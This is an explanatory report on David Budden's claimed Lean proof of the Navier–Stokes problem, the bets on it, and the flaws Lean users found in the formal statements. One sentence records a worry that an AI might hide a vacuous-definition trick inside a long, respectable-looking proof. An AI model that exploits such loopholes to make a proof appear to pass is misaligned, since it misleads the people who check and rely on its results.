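# David Budden's public bets on his claimed Navier–Stokes solution

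## Who is David Budden, and what did he claim to have solved?

David Budden is an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In December 2025 he was claiming to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, then one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. The proof was to be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Budden also bet money that he was right. Marcus Hutter and Isaac King bet against him, according to Simon74fe's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

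### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to each small parcel of fluid. Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official description of the problem, gives them for a fluid that nobody can compress. In compact notation they are

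$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here *u* is the velocity at each place and moment, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. The difficulty comes from the term (*u*·∇)*u*, which describes how the flow carries its own velocity along. This effect can squeeze motion into smaller and smaller regions, while viscosity spreads it out again. The question is whether viscosity always keeps the squeezing from continuing without limit.

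*Navier-Stokes in the news* (Cook, 2026) explains that the problem concerns technical properties of the solutions. To "solve Navier–Stokes" in this sense does not mean finding a formula for the flow. A flow that starts smooth, meaning that its velocity has derivatives of every order, either stays smooth for all time or breaks down at some finite moment. Mathematicians call this breakdown blowup. Fefferman notes that in a blowup the velocity grows without bound as that moment approaches.

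Mathematicians had partial answers long before Budden. They proved decades ago that flows in two dimensions stay smooth, though Fefferman warned that this gives no hint about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent in the two-dimensional case. In three dimensions, they could prove smoothness if the initial velocity is small enough, or for a short time that depends on the starting flow. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that the equations always have "weak" solutions, which satisfy them only in an averaged sense and might not be smooth. Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg later showed that the points where a weak solution becomes unbounded are too sparse to trace out a curve through space and time. Fefferman thought that going further with such methods would be very hard, and he expected that a solution would need "some deep, new ideas".

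The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each. Its rules provide for a resolution of this one in either direction, and a solver needs to prove only one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid moves | Outside force | What a proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
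| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for all time |
| B | A three-dimensional space that repeats like wallpaper | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |
| D | A three-dimensional space that repeats like wallpaper | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

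Fefferman's conditions also rule out trivial answers. In A and C, the starting velocity must decay faster than any power of the distance, and a solution counts only if its total energy stays below a fixed bound. In C and D, the force must be smooth and fade with time, so nobody can produce a blowup by applying an infinite force.

A and C could both be true, because A covers every flow without a force, while C requires only one example of blowup and allows a force. A blowup without a force would refute A and also prove C, since zero is an admissible force. A blowup that needs a force would prove C but would not settle A. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal AI system at the company proved C and D in September 2026, using a smooth force on a fluid at rest. Because the proof uses a force, it does not decide A or B.

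### Proofs in Lean

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and rely on other mathematicians to check them. In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. The file compiles when Lean accepts all of it without errors. Cook (2026) wrote in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. According to Scientific American, a Lean certificate all but guarantees that a proof is correct.

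That holds if the file leaves no step unproved and states the right theorem. A file can compile with either fault, and most of the argument about Budden's Lean code was about such faults.

The most obvious gap in a Lean proof is the keyword `sorry`, which an author puts where a proof should go. Lean issues a warning but treats the step as proved. The keyword has legitimate uses. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), a thread from the Lean community's forum, participant Tomas Skrivan drafted formal versions of the smoothness and breakdown statements and ended both with `sorry`, because Skrivan was only stating the problems.

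An axiom is a statement assumed without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses a few standard axioms, but users can add their own. Someone could declare as an axiom that no flow ever blows up and derive statement A from it in one line, and the file would compile. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and any `sorry` appears in the same list.

The command `native_decide` adds an axiom less visibly. It is meant for claims that a program can check, such as that a particular large number is prime. Normally the kernel would verify the calculation itself. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into fast machine code, runs it, and accepts the result by adding an axiom named `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who followed Budden's efforts closely, wrote in the comments under *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof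 claim* that Lean users consider this axiom unsound.

People on the forum disagreed about how much that matters. Jason Rute, writing in the same Zulip Chat Archive thread, thought people were overreacting. He considered the command inconsistent in theory but useful in practice, sometimes as a first step. Glazer called its use a yellow flag, and fair to criticise when someone says they have proved a famous conjecture. Another participant, Mirek Olšák, had a more basic complaint. A line in Budden's early code had reportedly used `native_decide` to prove that *e*⁻² is less than 0.14. The command cannot do this, because Lean treats a real number as an infinite object and no program can simply run the comparison. Snir Broshi then posted a proper proof a few lines long. It writes *e*⁻² as the square of *e*⁻¹, takes a known upper bound for *e*⁻¹ (about 0.3679) from Lean's library, and squares it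 to get roughly 0.1353. Glazer's standard seems right for a Millennium problem, especially when a proper proof is this short.

A wrong statement is harder to detect than any of these. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but only a person who knows the subject can judge, by reading the definitions, whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean users call a statement that doesn't express the intended problem a misformalization.

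In January 2026, Skrivan and Olšák found an error in a formal version of the problem from LeanDojo, a project that combines AI with Lean. According to Skrivan, Budden said he was using this version. Its claim is, roughly, that either smooth solutions exist or they break down. It defines how long a solution lasts as a real number *T*, but requires *T* to be infinite for the solution to count as lasting for all time. No real number is infinite, so under this definition no flow has a smooth solution that lasts for all time. Olšák proved this in a few lines of Lean.

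The breakdown half was also flawed. The definition gave a default value to the region of space in which the equations must hold, apparently in the belief that this fixed the region, but anyone can override a default. If the region is empty, a "solution" satisfies every equation because there is no point at which it could fail, and it can last as long as one likes, so nothing ever breaks down. Olšák posted the resulting file as a mock solution of the Millennium problem and jokingly invited readers to invest in his AI company, if he had one. He also pointed out that he and Skrivan had found three flaws before looking at the deeper mathematics. A proof that rested on these definitions would have established nothing about fluids, even if it had no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

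### Budden's background

Budden's work at DeepMind is documented from 2019, when he co-wrote *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore et al., 2019). The paper introduced a kind of neural network in which every neuron makes its own prediction of the answer, so the network can learn without the usual procedure of passing errors back through its layers. It lists Budden among four authors who contributed equally, all of them at DeepMind. Marcus Hutter, who later bet against Budden's claim, is also an author. He and Budden also co-wrote a paper on the same networks the following year, which is listed in the bibliography of *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (2020).

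*David Budden*, an undated profile from the Australian outlet Business News, describes a researcher with a doctorate in computer vision and artificial intelligence who was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and a world champion in robot soccer in 2014. This is probably the same person, since the name and field match, but the profile doesn't mention DeepMind. By January 2026 Budden had left DeepMind and had a new startup, according to Olšák, who did not name it.

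Budden's past at DeepMind affected how people first received his claim. By June 2025, members of the Lean forum were discussing press reports that DeepMind and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano were working on Navier–Stokes (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard later recalled that Budden's time there had given him some extra credence at the very beginning, but that this "all fell apart within a few hours".

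DeepMind published a paper on the subject in September 2025, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025), but Budden is not among its 22 authors, 17 of whom are at Google DeepMind. The researchers used neural networks to search for unstable blowups in three simpler systems of fluid equations. The slightest change to the starting flow makes these blowups disappear, so ordinary simulations tend to miss them. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) called the work significant progress towards the Millennium problem, but the work did not solve the problem, and nobody involved said that it had.

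Wang and colleagues were also looking for flows that break down. Their suggested route to the prize is to find increasingly unstable blowups in a frictionless fluid, in the hope that one of them survives when viscosity is added back. If Budden was claiming that flows always stay smooth, his claim was the opposite of what his former employer's team hoped to find, and the team's progress did not support it.

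### What he claimed

Budden first announced his solution no later than 21 December 2025, though the exact date is not established. By then Simon74fe, who ran the Manifold question, was already ruling on what would happen if Budden released several versions of his proof. Most of the discussion took place on X (formerly Twitter).

It is also unclear which of the four statements he meant. The most specific description comes from Tim Freeman, who wrote on the Lean forum on 2 January 2026 that Budden claimed to have a Lean proof that the equation is "well behaved", which would mean A or B. But Freeman was new to the forum and was asking where to find the discussion, so his second-hand summary is weak evidence of what Budden had said. The other evidence favors neither smoothness nor breakdown. The LeanDojo version, which Skrivan said Budden was using, covers both, and a term of one bet, as Timothy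 Chow quoted it on the forum, refers only to "a solution" to the problem. None of Budden's posts quoted on the forum or the Manifold page mentions A, B, C or D.

People who followed him also disagreed about whether he was announcing a finished Lean proof or promising one. Freeman thought he already had it. Rute, who had looked at the code Budden posted, read his statements as "ambitious promises to deliver", partly because Budden had talked of writing all the code at the last minute. Both could be right if Budden thought he had worked out the mathematics but still had to write it in Lean, though this is a guess.

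The forum contains only one remark by Budden about the part AI played. On 5 January 2026 Eric Wieser, a regular there, quoted a post in which Budden complained about Lean, said that he still meant to finish, and added, "I'm fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs". Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The remark suggests that he was working with LLMs, but doesn't show whether they supplied the mathematical ideas, translated his ideas into Lean, or did both. Olšák suspected that the first file came from asking a chatbot to translate a mathematical document because it contained so many errors, though he said he was only imagining this.

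## Who bet against him, and for how much?

The best-documented bet was for $10,000. On 2 January 2026 Timothy Chow, a participant in the Zulip Chat Archive thread, pointed out that "the $10,000 bet" depended on Budden uploading a paper in 2025. A few hours later he quoted the term, which begins "DB bets that he will upload a paper to arXiv.org". DB is evidently David Budden, and arXiv is the site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The paper had to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and Mirek Olšák added that the Clay Mathematics Institute had to recognise it as a solution.

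The date of the bet isn't known, but the terms must have been written before their deadline at the end of 2025. Somebody had probably accepted them, because Chow wondered whether the bet would "collapse" if arXiv's moderators rejected the paper, and that would be an odd question if nobody had taken up the offer.

The stakes are less clear. Eric Wieser wrote in the same thread that engaging with Budden at the right time could bring someone "a $10k reward". If Wieser meant this bet, Budden stood to lose $10,000. The other side's stake is unknown, as are the odds, so the $10,000 alone doesn't show how confident Budden needed to be. If both sides risked $10,000, he could expect to gain only if his chance of winning was above 50%. If the other side risked $50,000, any chance above one in six would have been enough.

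### Marcus Hutter

Nobody in the forum thread named who bet against Budden, but Simon74fe wrote in *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* that a validated proof would mean Budden "wins his bet with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King". This sentence was on the page by 24 December 2025 and refers to an existing bet, so both men had apparently accepted by then. The page gives no dollar amounts, odds or date of agreement.

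Hutter, a former co-author of Budden's who knew his work, is an AI researcher best known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. A Manifold question written between mid-2023 and late 2024, *On December 31, 2025, will the Hutter prize record be above 8.85?*, describes him as a DeepMind employee, but that doesn't establish where he worked when he made the bet.

Since 2006, Hutter has also run the Hutter Prize, which pays people who compress a large sample of Wikipedia more tightly than anyone before them. When the older Manifold question opened, the record was a compression ratio of 8.76, and a new entry had to reach at least 8.85. A computer can measure this ratio directly, whereas the $10,000 bet depended on a judgement by the Clay Mathematics Institute.

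Hutter was plausibly the counterparty in the $10,000 bet, but this is unconfirmed. The subject fits, and so does the timing, since the bet mentioned on the Manifold page was running in the last days of 2025. The Manifold question is compatible with the term Chow quoted, although the question is about a Lean proof and the term is about a paper and does not mention Lean. Simon74fe was asking how the Lean proof would turn out and mentioned the bet only as something that depended on it. The question's deadline of 31 January 2026 was also for the Lean proof and need not have applied to any bet.

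Everything that makes Hutter a plausible counterparty also applies to King. Simon74fe wrote of "his bet" with both of them and called it "the bet" elsewhere on the page. Read literally, this means one bet with two people on the other side, who might have shared the $10,000 or risked that much each. It could also be a loose description of two separate bets, only one of which was for $10,000.

### Isaac King

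Even less is known about King's part. *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* gives his name without an introduction, so Simon74fe may have expected Manifold users to recognise it, but the name alone is not enough to identify him. His stake, his profession and any earlier connection with Budden are unknown. It is also unclear whether he agreed to the same terms as Hutter.

### The $1,000 donation and other possible takers

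The charity donation is mentioned only once. In the Zulip Chat Archive thread, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether it was a mistake to refuse to engage with the affair on Twitter. Wieser replied that engaging might be a poor use of time academically, but could bring in the $10,000 "or at least a $1k charity donation".

Wieser did not say who would make the donation, which charity would get it, or what would trigger it. "At least" suggests a smaller sum that was easier to obtain. It might have been a consolation offer from Budden to people who examined his work, or a promise by someone else. We can't tell whether it was a bet without knowing the condition, since a bet needs someone on the other side who could lose. There is no sign that anyone took it up.

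It is also unclear from Wieser's remark whether other people could still bet against Budden. He made it on 2 January, after the deadline for uploading the paper. If the $10,000 was still available to newcomers, it may have been a separate offer with a later deadline, or a reward for something else, such as finding an error. Wieser may also have been describing the existing bet loosely, so his remark is weak evidence for adding another $10,000 to the total.

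No other taker is documented. Chow suggested offering Budden a $1 million bet, but nobody in the thread made the offer. Traders on the Manifold question bet play money with one another, so their stakes don't belong in a dollar total either.

### The $45,000 total

The source of the total of about $45,000 for all the bets is unknown. Nobody in the forum thread mentioned a total, and only $10,000 can be matched to a documented bet. That leaves about $35,000 unexplained, or $34,000 if the total includes the charity donation.

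The missing $35,000 can be assigned to King only if Hutter was the counterparty for the $10,000, the total counts only one side's money, and nobody else bet. None of these is established. If the total counts both sides, the $10,000 bet would account for $20,000 at even odds, leaving $25,000, or $12,500 a side if the rest was also at even odds. The total could also include offers that nobody accepted. Until someone documents the individual stakes, $45,000 is best treated as an unverified total, not as the amount Budden stood to lose.

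### Why they bet

How the bets came about is unclear. The two sides may have agreed to terms on Twitter, where most of the discussion took place. Chow, who was not a party to the $10,000 bet, quoted it word for word, which suggests that its terms were public.

Neither the Zulip Chat Archive thread nor the Manifold page contains an explanation of the bets from Budden, Hutter or King. Kevin Buzzard complained on 2 January that a journalist had contacted him about the affair that day, but it is not known whether any journalist got an explanation from the three.

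Otherwise, there are only other people's guesses about Budden's motives. Olšák described a "common belief" that Budden was making bold claims to draw attention to his new startup, but offered no evidence for this and was talking about the claims in general, not the bets. Chow suggested that Budden might agree to a larger bet in exchange for publicity and help with Lean, but no such bet existed. Budden may simply have expected to win. On 5 January, after the deadline for the $10,000 bet, he was still saying that he meant to finish the proof.

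The table lists the $10,000 bet separately because its counterparty is unconfirmed, so it may be the same bet as Hutter's, King's or both.

| Counterparty | Date | Budden's stake | Other side's stake | Odds | Deadline | Offered or accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Before the end of 2025 | Probably $10,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Upload by 31 December 2025 | Probably accepted | Zulip Chat Archive |
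| Marcus Hutter | By 24 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently accepted | *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* |
| Isaac King | By 24 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently accepted | *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* |
| Unknown (charity donation) | By 2 January 2026 | $1,000, if Budden was the donor | Unknown, if any | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly offered; no sign of acceptance | Zulip Chat Archive |

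## What would have counted as winning?

To win the $10,000 bet, Budden had to upload a solution to arXiv "during the calendar year 2025", and the Clay Mathematics Institute had to recognise it. The Zulip Chat Archive thread contains the exact wording of the first condition, but only Mirek Olšák's summary of the second. Olšák paraphrased the first condition, writing "submitting" where the original has "upload", so the original second condition may not have used his word "recognizing" either. The second condition would have been harder to meet if it required Clay to award the prize than if any public endorsement was enough.

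### The argument over "upload"

arXiv doesn't post everything that people send it. Its moderators can hold a paper for weeks or reject it, and someone who rarely publishes in a field may first need an endorser, a researcher who vouches for them. Chow had run into delays and endorsement trouble himself, which is why he worried about a rejection.

Another participant, Ruben Van de Velde, asked whether the 2025 deadline was for uploading the paper or publishing it. Chow saw no problem if Budden started the upload in 2025 and arXiv posted the paper in 2026. It was unclear whether the upload would count if arXiv rejected the paper.

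Olšák replied that the terms did not strictly require arXiv to accept the paper. He thought Budden would still win if arXiv rejected his solution but he published the same solution elsewhere and eventually got Clay's recognition. Chow found that reading reasonable, but thought one could just as well say that a paper that never appears on arXiv hasn't been uploaded.

Chow's reading fits the word better. It also fits the purpose of the condition, which was presumably to establish a public text and a date. If arXiv rejected the paper, there would be no public copy, and the other side would have to rely on Budden's own records of what he sent and when. But the disagreement matters only if Clay later recognised a paper that arXiv had rejected, and then it would be hard to argue that Budden deserved to lose.

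| What happens | If "upload" means that the paper appears on arXiv | If sending the paper is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Budden sends nothing in 2025 | He loses at once | He loses at once |
| He sends a paper in 2025 and arXiv posts it in 2026 | Condition met, in Chow's view | Condition met |
| He sends a paper in 2025 and the moderators reject it | He loses | He can still win if Clay recognises the same solution |
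| The paper appears in 2025 but Clay never recognises it | He never wins, but the date of his loss is unclear | The same |

### Clay's rules and the earliest possible win

Clay's recognition was much harder to get than a place on arXiv. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, set out a long procedure. A solution must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The journal must have a named editorial board, an editor who can find suitable referees, a published refereeing process and a listing in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications. arXiv does not referee papers, so an upload there would not normally meet this first requirement.

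Mathematicians must then have at least two years to examine the proof, and it must win general acceptance among them. Clay judges whether it has done so, and may look at what independent researchers publish about the proof, how often conferences discuss it and whether it wins awards. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a summary on its website, the institute will not consider a solution until it has met all of these conditions. If Clay then decides the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The committee reports "within a reasonable time", and Clay decides whether to award the prize.

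If Budden had posted a correct paper on 31 December 2025 and a journal had taken a year to referee and publish it, the two-year wait would have ended in late 2028, and the committee would have started only after that. Clay can relax its conditions for a journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Even if it had counted the arXiv posting itself as publication, though, the wait would have lasted until 31 December 2027. Budden could therefore hardly have won before 2028, but he could lose as soon as 2025 ended.

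Neither side could have asked Clay for an early ruling, because the institute accepts no direct submissions and no requests to recognise a solution. It also ignores supplementary material from the author, so Budden could not have helped his case by sending a Lean file. It keeps its deliberations confidential, normally for fifty years, and gives no reasons to people whose solutions it has evaluated. Only the award of the prize would clearly have met the second condition.

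If the paper had reached arXiv but convinced nobody, the bet could have stayed open indefinitely. The quoted term sets a deadline for the upload but not for Clay's recognition, though the full terms may have included one. Clay doesn't have to announce that it has rejected a paper, and it can reconsider a negative decision after two more years if new information appears. A closing date before the end of 2027 would have prevented this but made the bet impossible for Budden to win.

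Later events show how slowly the Clay Mathematics Institute moves even when a proof looks convincing. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released its proof of C and D. Three days later, in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), Clay welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled", but called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". Bettors could easily disagree about whether such a statement counts as recognition. I would not count it, given the word "apparently", but terms that named the prize would have avoided the doubt.

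The terms of Isaac King's bet are unknown. *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* has the closest known condition, which is that the mathematical community accept the proof as correct. This is a looser test than Clay's, because mathematicians can accept a proof years before the institute acts. But Simon74fe wrote the condition for a Manifold question and may have simplified the bet's terms. If King agreed to the same terms as in the $10,000 bet, the same timeline would apply to him.

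### Could Lean have decided the bet?

A bet on a Lean proof would avoid the long wait, because a computer checks the proof. Chow suggested a $1 million bet of this kind. He called Lean "the arbiter", but he still wanted an independent third party to settle the bet, and he proposed Clay. That was unrealistic because Clay doesn't take requests. Someone else would have had to settle the bet, and they would have needed to do more than run the software.

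If a bet only required a file to compile, someone could easily win it by adding a convenient axiom. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* tells authors to run Lean's automatic check for axioms, which should find only the three standard ones. It then turns to whether the work proves what its author claims, a question it calls "more complex than it seems".

Software can help with part of that question too. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) discusses two tools, Comparator and SafeVerify, that work from a "challenge file". Someone both sides trust writes the theorem in this file, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof. The claimant supplies the proof separately, and the tool checks that it proves the theorem as written in the challenge file. Elliot Glazer imagined a website for the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, where anyone could paste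 in a proof and get either congratulations or the first error.

With these tools, the judge's work would have come at the start of the bet. Budden and his counterparties would have had to agree on a challenge file, and if it stated the wrong theorem, the software would have checked the proof against the wrong theorem. On 28 December 2025, three days before the upload deadline, Rute thought that the collections of formal problems from LeanDojo and DeepMind came close to providing such files. He still saw several obstacles, including the collections' reliance on code from outside Lean's main library.

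The play-money question on Manifold ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Simon74fe first ruled that if the proof had both a wrong problem statement and an unproved axiom, the wrong statement would count as the reason for failure. Glazer pointed out that anyone can find an axiom automatically, while checking a statement may take a lot of manual work, so people would probably stop once they had found the axiom. Simon74fe then added that if nobody checked the statement, the question would resolve as an incomplete proof.

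### How the LeanDojo statement failed

LeanDojo's version of the problem, which Skrivan said Budden was using, was the obvious candidate for a challenge file, but it would have been a very bad one. In outline, it asked for a proof that

$$(\text{every flow stays smooth forever})\ \text{ or }\ (\text{some flow breaks down}).$$

On 2 January 2026, following Skrivan's suggestions in the Zulip Chat Archive thread, Olšák showed in a few lines of Lean that the definitions made both halves false.

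The first half fails because *T*, the lifetime of a lasting solution, is a real number, and the file requires it to equal infinity. Lean compares the two in a larger number system made up of the real numbers and one extra point called infinity. No real number equals that extra point, so no solution meets the requirement. Eric Wieser suggested shortening the whole proof to a single command, `nofun`.

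The other refutation deals with breakdown, which in this file meant, roughly, that some solution ends and no other solution lasts longer. Olšák took an arbitrary solution and made a copy, replacing the region where the equations must hold with the empty set and increasing the lifetime from *T* to *T* + 1. The copy still had to satisfy four conditions (the equation of motion, incompressibility, smooth velocity and smooth pressure), but all four hold automatically in an empty region. The copy therefore outlasts the original, and since this works for any solution, breakdown as the file defined it never occurs.

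Even someone with a correct solution to the real problem could therefore not have proved the full statement, and a bet that relied on it could not have been won honestly. Its separate parts, however, were too easy to prove. The same definitions let anyone prove that a particular flow has no smooth solution lasting forever, which looks like a blowup, and also that no flow breaks down, which looks like smoothness. A careless judge could have accepted a "proof" of either answer because it compiled.

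Skrivan worried that an AI might find this trick and hide it in a long, respectable-looking proof. Jason Rute was less concerned because he expected the Lean community to quickly examine any claimed proof of a Millennium problem and find out whether it contained real mathematics or just broken Lean. He was probably right, since Skrivan and Olšák needed only a few hours to break the LeanDojo statement. But this scrutiny comes from people, so the bettors would still have needed a judge.

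Even with both halves repaired, the statement would have had another flaw. If "breaks down" simply means "does not stay smooth", the statement has the form "P or not P", which logic alone proves. Clay's A and C are not exact opposites, but "A or C" is still easy to prove. If A is true, then "A or C" is true. If A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, and that flow also serves as the example for C.

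The only gap is that this flow has one particular viscosity, while C needs an example for every viscosity. A change of scale closes it. If *u*(*x*, *t*) is an unforced flow with viscosity *ν*, then for any positive number *a*

$$v(x,t)=a\,u(x,at)$$

is a flow with viscosity *aν*, provided that the pressure is rescaled to *a*²*p*(*x*, *at*). Every term in the equation of motion is multiplied by *a*², so the equation still balances. In effect, the same motion runs *a* times faster in a fluid that is *a* times more viscous, and a breakdown at one viscosity gives a breakdown at all of them. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, LeanDojo's current guide to its collection, points to a compiled proof of the combined statement that uses only zero force and this scaling. Nobody could prove the broken statement, but anyone could have proved the repaired one.

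### Warnings before Budden's claim

Lean users had noticed these problems nine months before Budden's claim. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, Joseph (2025) announced the LeanDojo collection on 17 March 2025 and invited corrections, explaining that its author was not a mathematician. Kim Morrison replied within two hours that the Navier–Stokes statement did not yet cover all flows. It covered only whether one given starting flow stayed smooth or broke down. Joseph proposed a version that covered every flow, the form Olšák later refuted.

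In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro asked whether the either/or statement was trivially true. Morrison agreed, adding that a solver has to pick one side to win the prize. Johan Commelin said that a valid proof would have to begin by choosing a side. A human judge could sensibly apply that rule, but the statement itself doesn't enforce it. Morrison also warned about the default values, and Skrivan showed that, for the region, this meant a person could "claim $1M by setting domain to an empty set". Joseph asked how to fix it, but the loophole was still there when Skrivan looked again in January 2026.

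By then Glazer had been encouraging people to use the LeanDojo version, while saying on Twitter that it needed more scrutiny. After the refutations, he criticised the project for giving one of its own Navier–Stokes statements a completeness score of 5 out of 5. Olšák reported the problem to LeanDojo on 3 January.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* dates the repair of the empty-region loophole to April 2026, more than a year after Skrivan first described it. LeanDojo removed the either/or statement in June and, after it reappeared in July, removed it again in September. The collection now lists A, B, C and D separately, and a claimant must prove one of them without `sorry` or extra axioms. The September review also led LeanDojo to withdraw its statements of two other Millennium problems as valid targets. One of these, the Hodge conjecture, was vacuously true because its definitions described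 geometric objects with no points, a flaw much like the one Olšák had used.

None of this would have changed the result of the $10,000 bet, which depended on a paper and on Clay. Clay considers only papers that address its official problem description, so a proof about an empty region would not have qualified.

### The proposed replacement

On 3 January Rute suggested putting a correct statement somewhere more official, either in Lean's main library or in Formal Conjectures, DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems written in Lean. The paper *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,615 problem statements in the collection, 1,029 of them open research conjectures. Experts review new entries, but Yaël Dillies, one of the reviewers, admitted approving some wrong statements the week before.

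Skrivan posted a draft that afternoon. It fixed the region as all of three-dimensional space, so nobody could swap in an empty one. It also required a solution to hold for all positive times, which removed the troublesome lifetime *T*, and stated smoothness and breakdown as separate theorems.

The draft was written by someone who had just found similar errors, but it had a serious gap of its own, which nobody in the thread mentioned. It required the starting velocity to be smooth and to fade at large distances, but not to be incompressible. Suppose the starting flow pushes fluid outward from a point. A smooth solution would have to be incompressible at every later moment, and so by continuity at the start as well, but this starting flow is not. No smooth solution exists, so the draft's breakdown theorem would have followed without any blowup.

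The participants were more concerned with how to combine the two theorems. In Formal Conjectures, the solver of an open question usually fills in "true" or "false". That format did not suit a problem with four accepted answers that aren't simple opposites. Wieser pointed to Clay's wording, and Skrivan decided to write out A, B, C and D separately. He submitted them to Formal Conjectures as request 1457, less than 90 minutes after posting the draft. Dillies had warned that the review might take a while.

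Wieser also suggested adding results that mathematicians had already proved about the equations. AI systems would probably prove those long before the main problem, and if one was impossible or suspiciously easy to prove, that would reveal an error in the definitions. Skrivan left this to others because at least one known result seemed to need mathematics that Lean's library did not yet have.

It isn't clear whether the reviewers accepted Skrivan's request as he wrote it. Formal Conjectures now contains the four statements, under names close to those in his draft, so its file is probably based on his work. The file follows Fefferman's official description condition by condition and requires the starting flow to be incompressible. It also includes Clay's correction to that description, which requires the pressure to repeat along with the velocity in the repeating versions of the problem.

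OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean code for the September 2026 proof, also treats C and D as separate results and proves each for every positive viscosity. After these corrections, people making a bet could at least name one of the four statements in Lean as its target. Budden and his counterparties had no reliable way to do that in December 2025.

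## What did Budden publish, and were the bets settled?

Budden released fragments of Lean code but no complete proof, and he apparently did not upload a paper in 2025. If so, he lost the $10,000 bet when the year ended. There is no known public record of him conceding or paying that bet or any other.

### The Lean files

In the Zulip Chat Archive thread on 3 January 2026, Jason Rute gave the fullest account of what Budden had released. Rute counted two Lean files that Budden had posted at different times, at least one screenshot, and another file that Budden had sent privately to Elliot Glazer and mentioned on Twitter. Most of the dates below come from other people's reactions, so they show only that something existed by then.

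| Date | What Budden released | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probably by 22 December 2025 | Early Lean code | Did not compile; circular, with many axioms |
| By 23 December 2025 | `ns-lite.lean`, possibly the same code | Widely dismissed as invalid |
| By 2 January 2026 | A file that compiled | Basic results, far from a full proof |
| By 3 January 2026 | A screenshot | Many errors still to fix |
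| By 5 January 2026 | A post complaining about Lean | He still meant to finish |

Kevin Buzzard recalled that Budden posted the early code on the first day as evidence that he was onto something. The code did not compile, and Buzzard considered the matter closed. Mirek Olšák found so many errors in the first file that he suspected nobody had tried to run Lean on it.

Rute also called the early files "very circular" because they relied on many axioms and assumptions. Nobody in the thread quoted these assumptions, but a file could be circular if, for example, it assumed that the speed of every flow stays below some limit. Smoothness would then follow from mathematics known for decades, but proving that such a limit exists is the hard part of the problem. Even if such a file compiled, it would prove only that flows stay smooth if their speed stays bounded.

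The `native_decide` line belongs to this early stage. In the comments under *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, Glazer linked to a post on X as an example of what should count as failure by axiom. The post's ID encodes its posting time, which was about 04:00 UTC on 22 December. The post was probably about Budden's code, since Glazer was discussing how Budden's proof might fail. If so, the code was public by then.

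Olšák objected to the line for an intermediate step, the true claim that *e*⁻² is less than 0.14. If Budden used `native_decide` there, as Olšák had heard, Lean would have reported an error and failed to compile the file, rather than accepting the line with an extra, possibly unsound axiom. Such an error has little bearing on whether Budden's mathematics was right, but it fits Olšák's suspicion that nobody had run the code.

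### The one-dimensional definition

Glazer wrote on the Manifold page that everyone agreed `ns-lite.lean` was invalid, but that apparently nobody had checked whether it stated the right problem. Another commenter then looked at what they took to be this file and found an error in `NSSolution`, the definition of a solution. The definition described the physical quantities as functions that take one real number and return one real number.

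That is far too little information to describe a fluid in three dimensions. The velocity depends on three coordinates and the time, and it has three components of its own. The pressure depends on the same four numbers but is a single number:

$$u:\mathbb{R}^3\times[0,\infty)\to\mathbb{R}^3,\qquad p:\mathbb{R}^3\times[0,\infty)\to\mathbb{R}.$$

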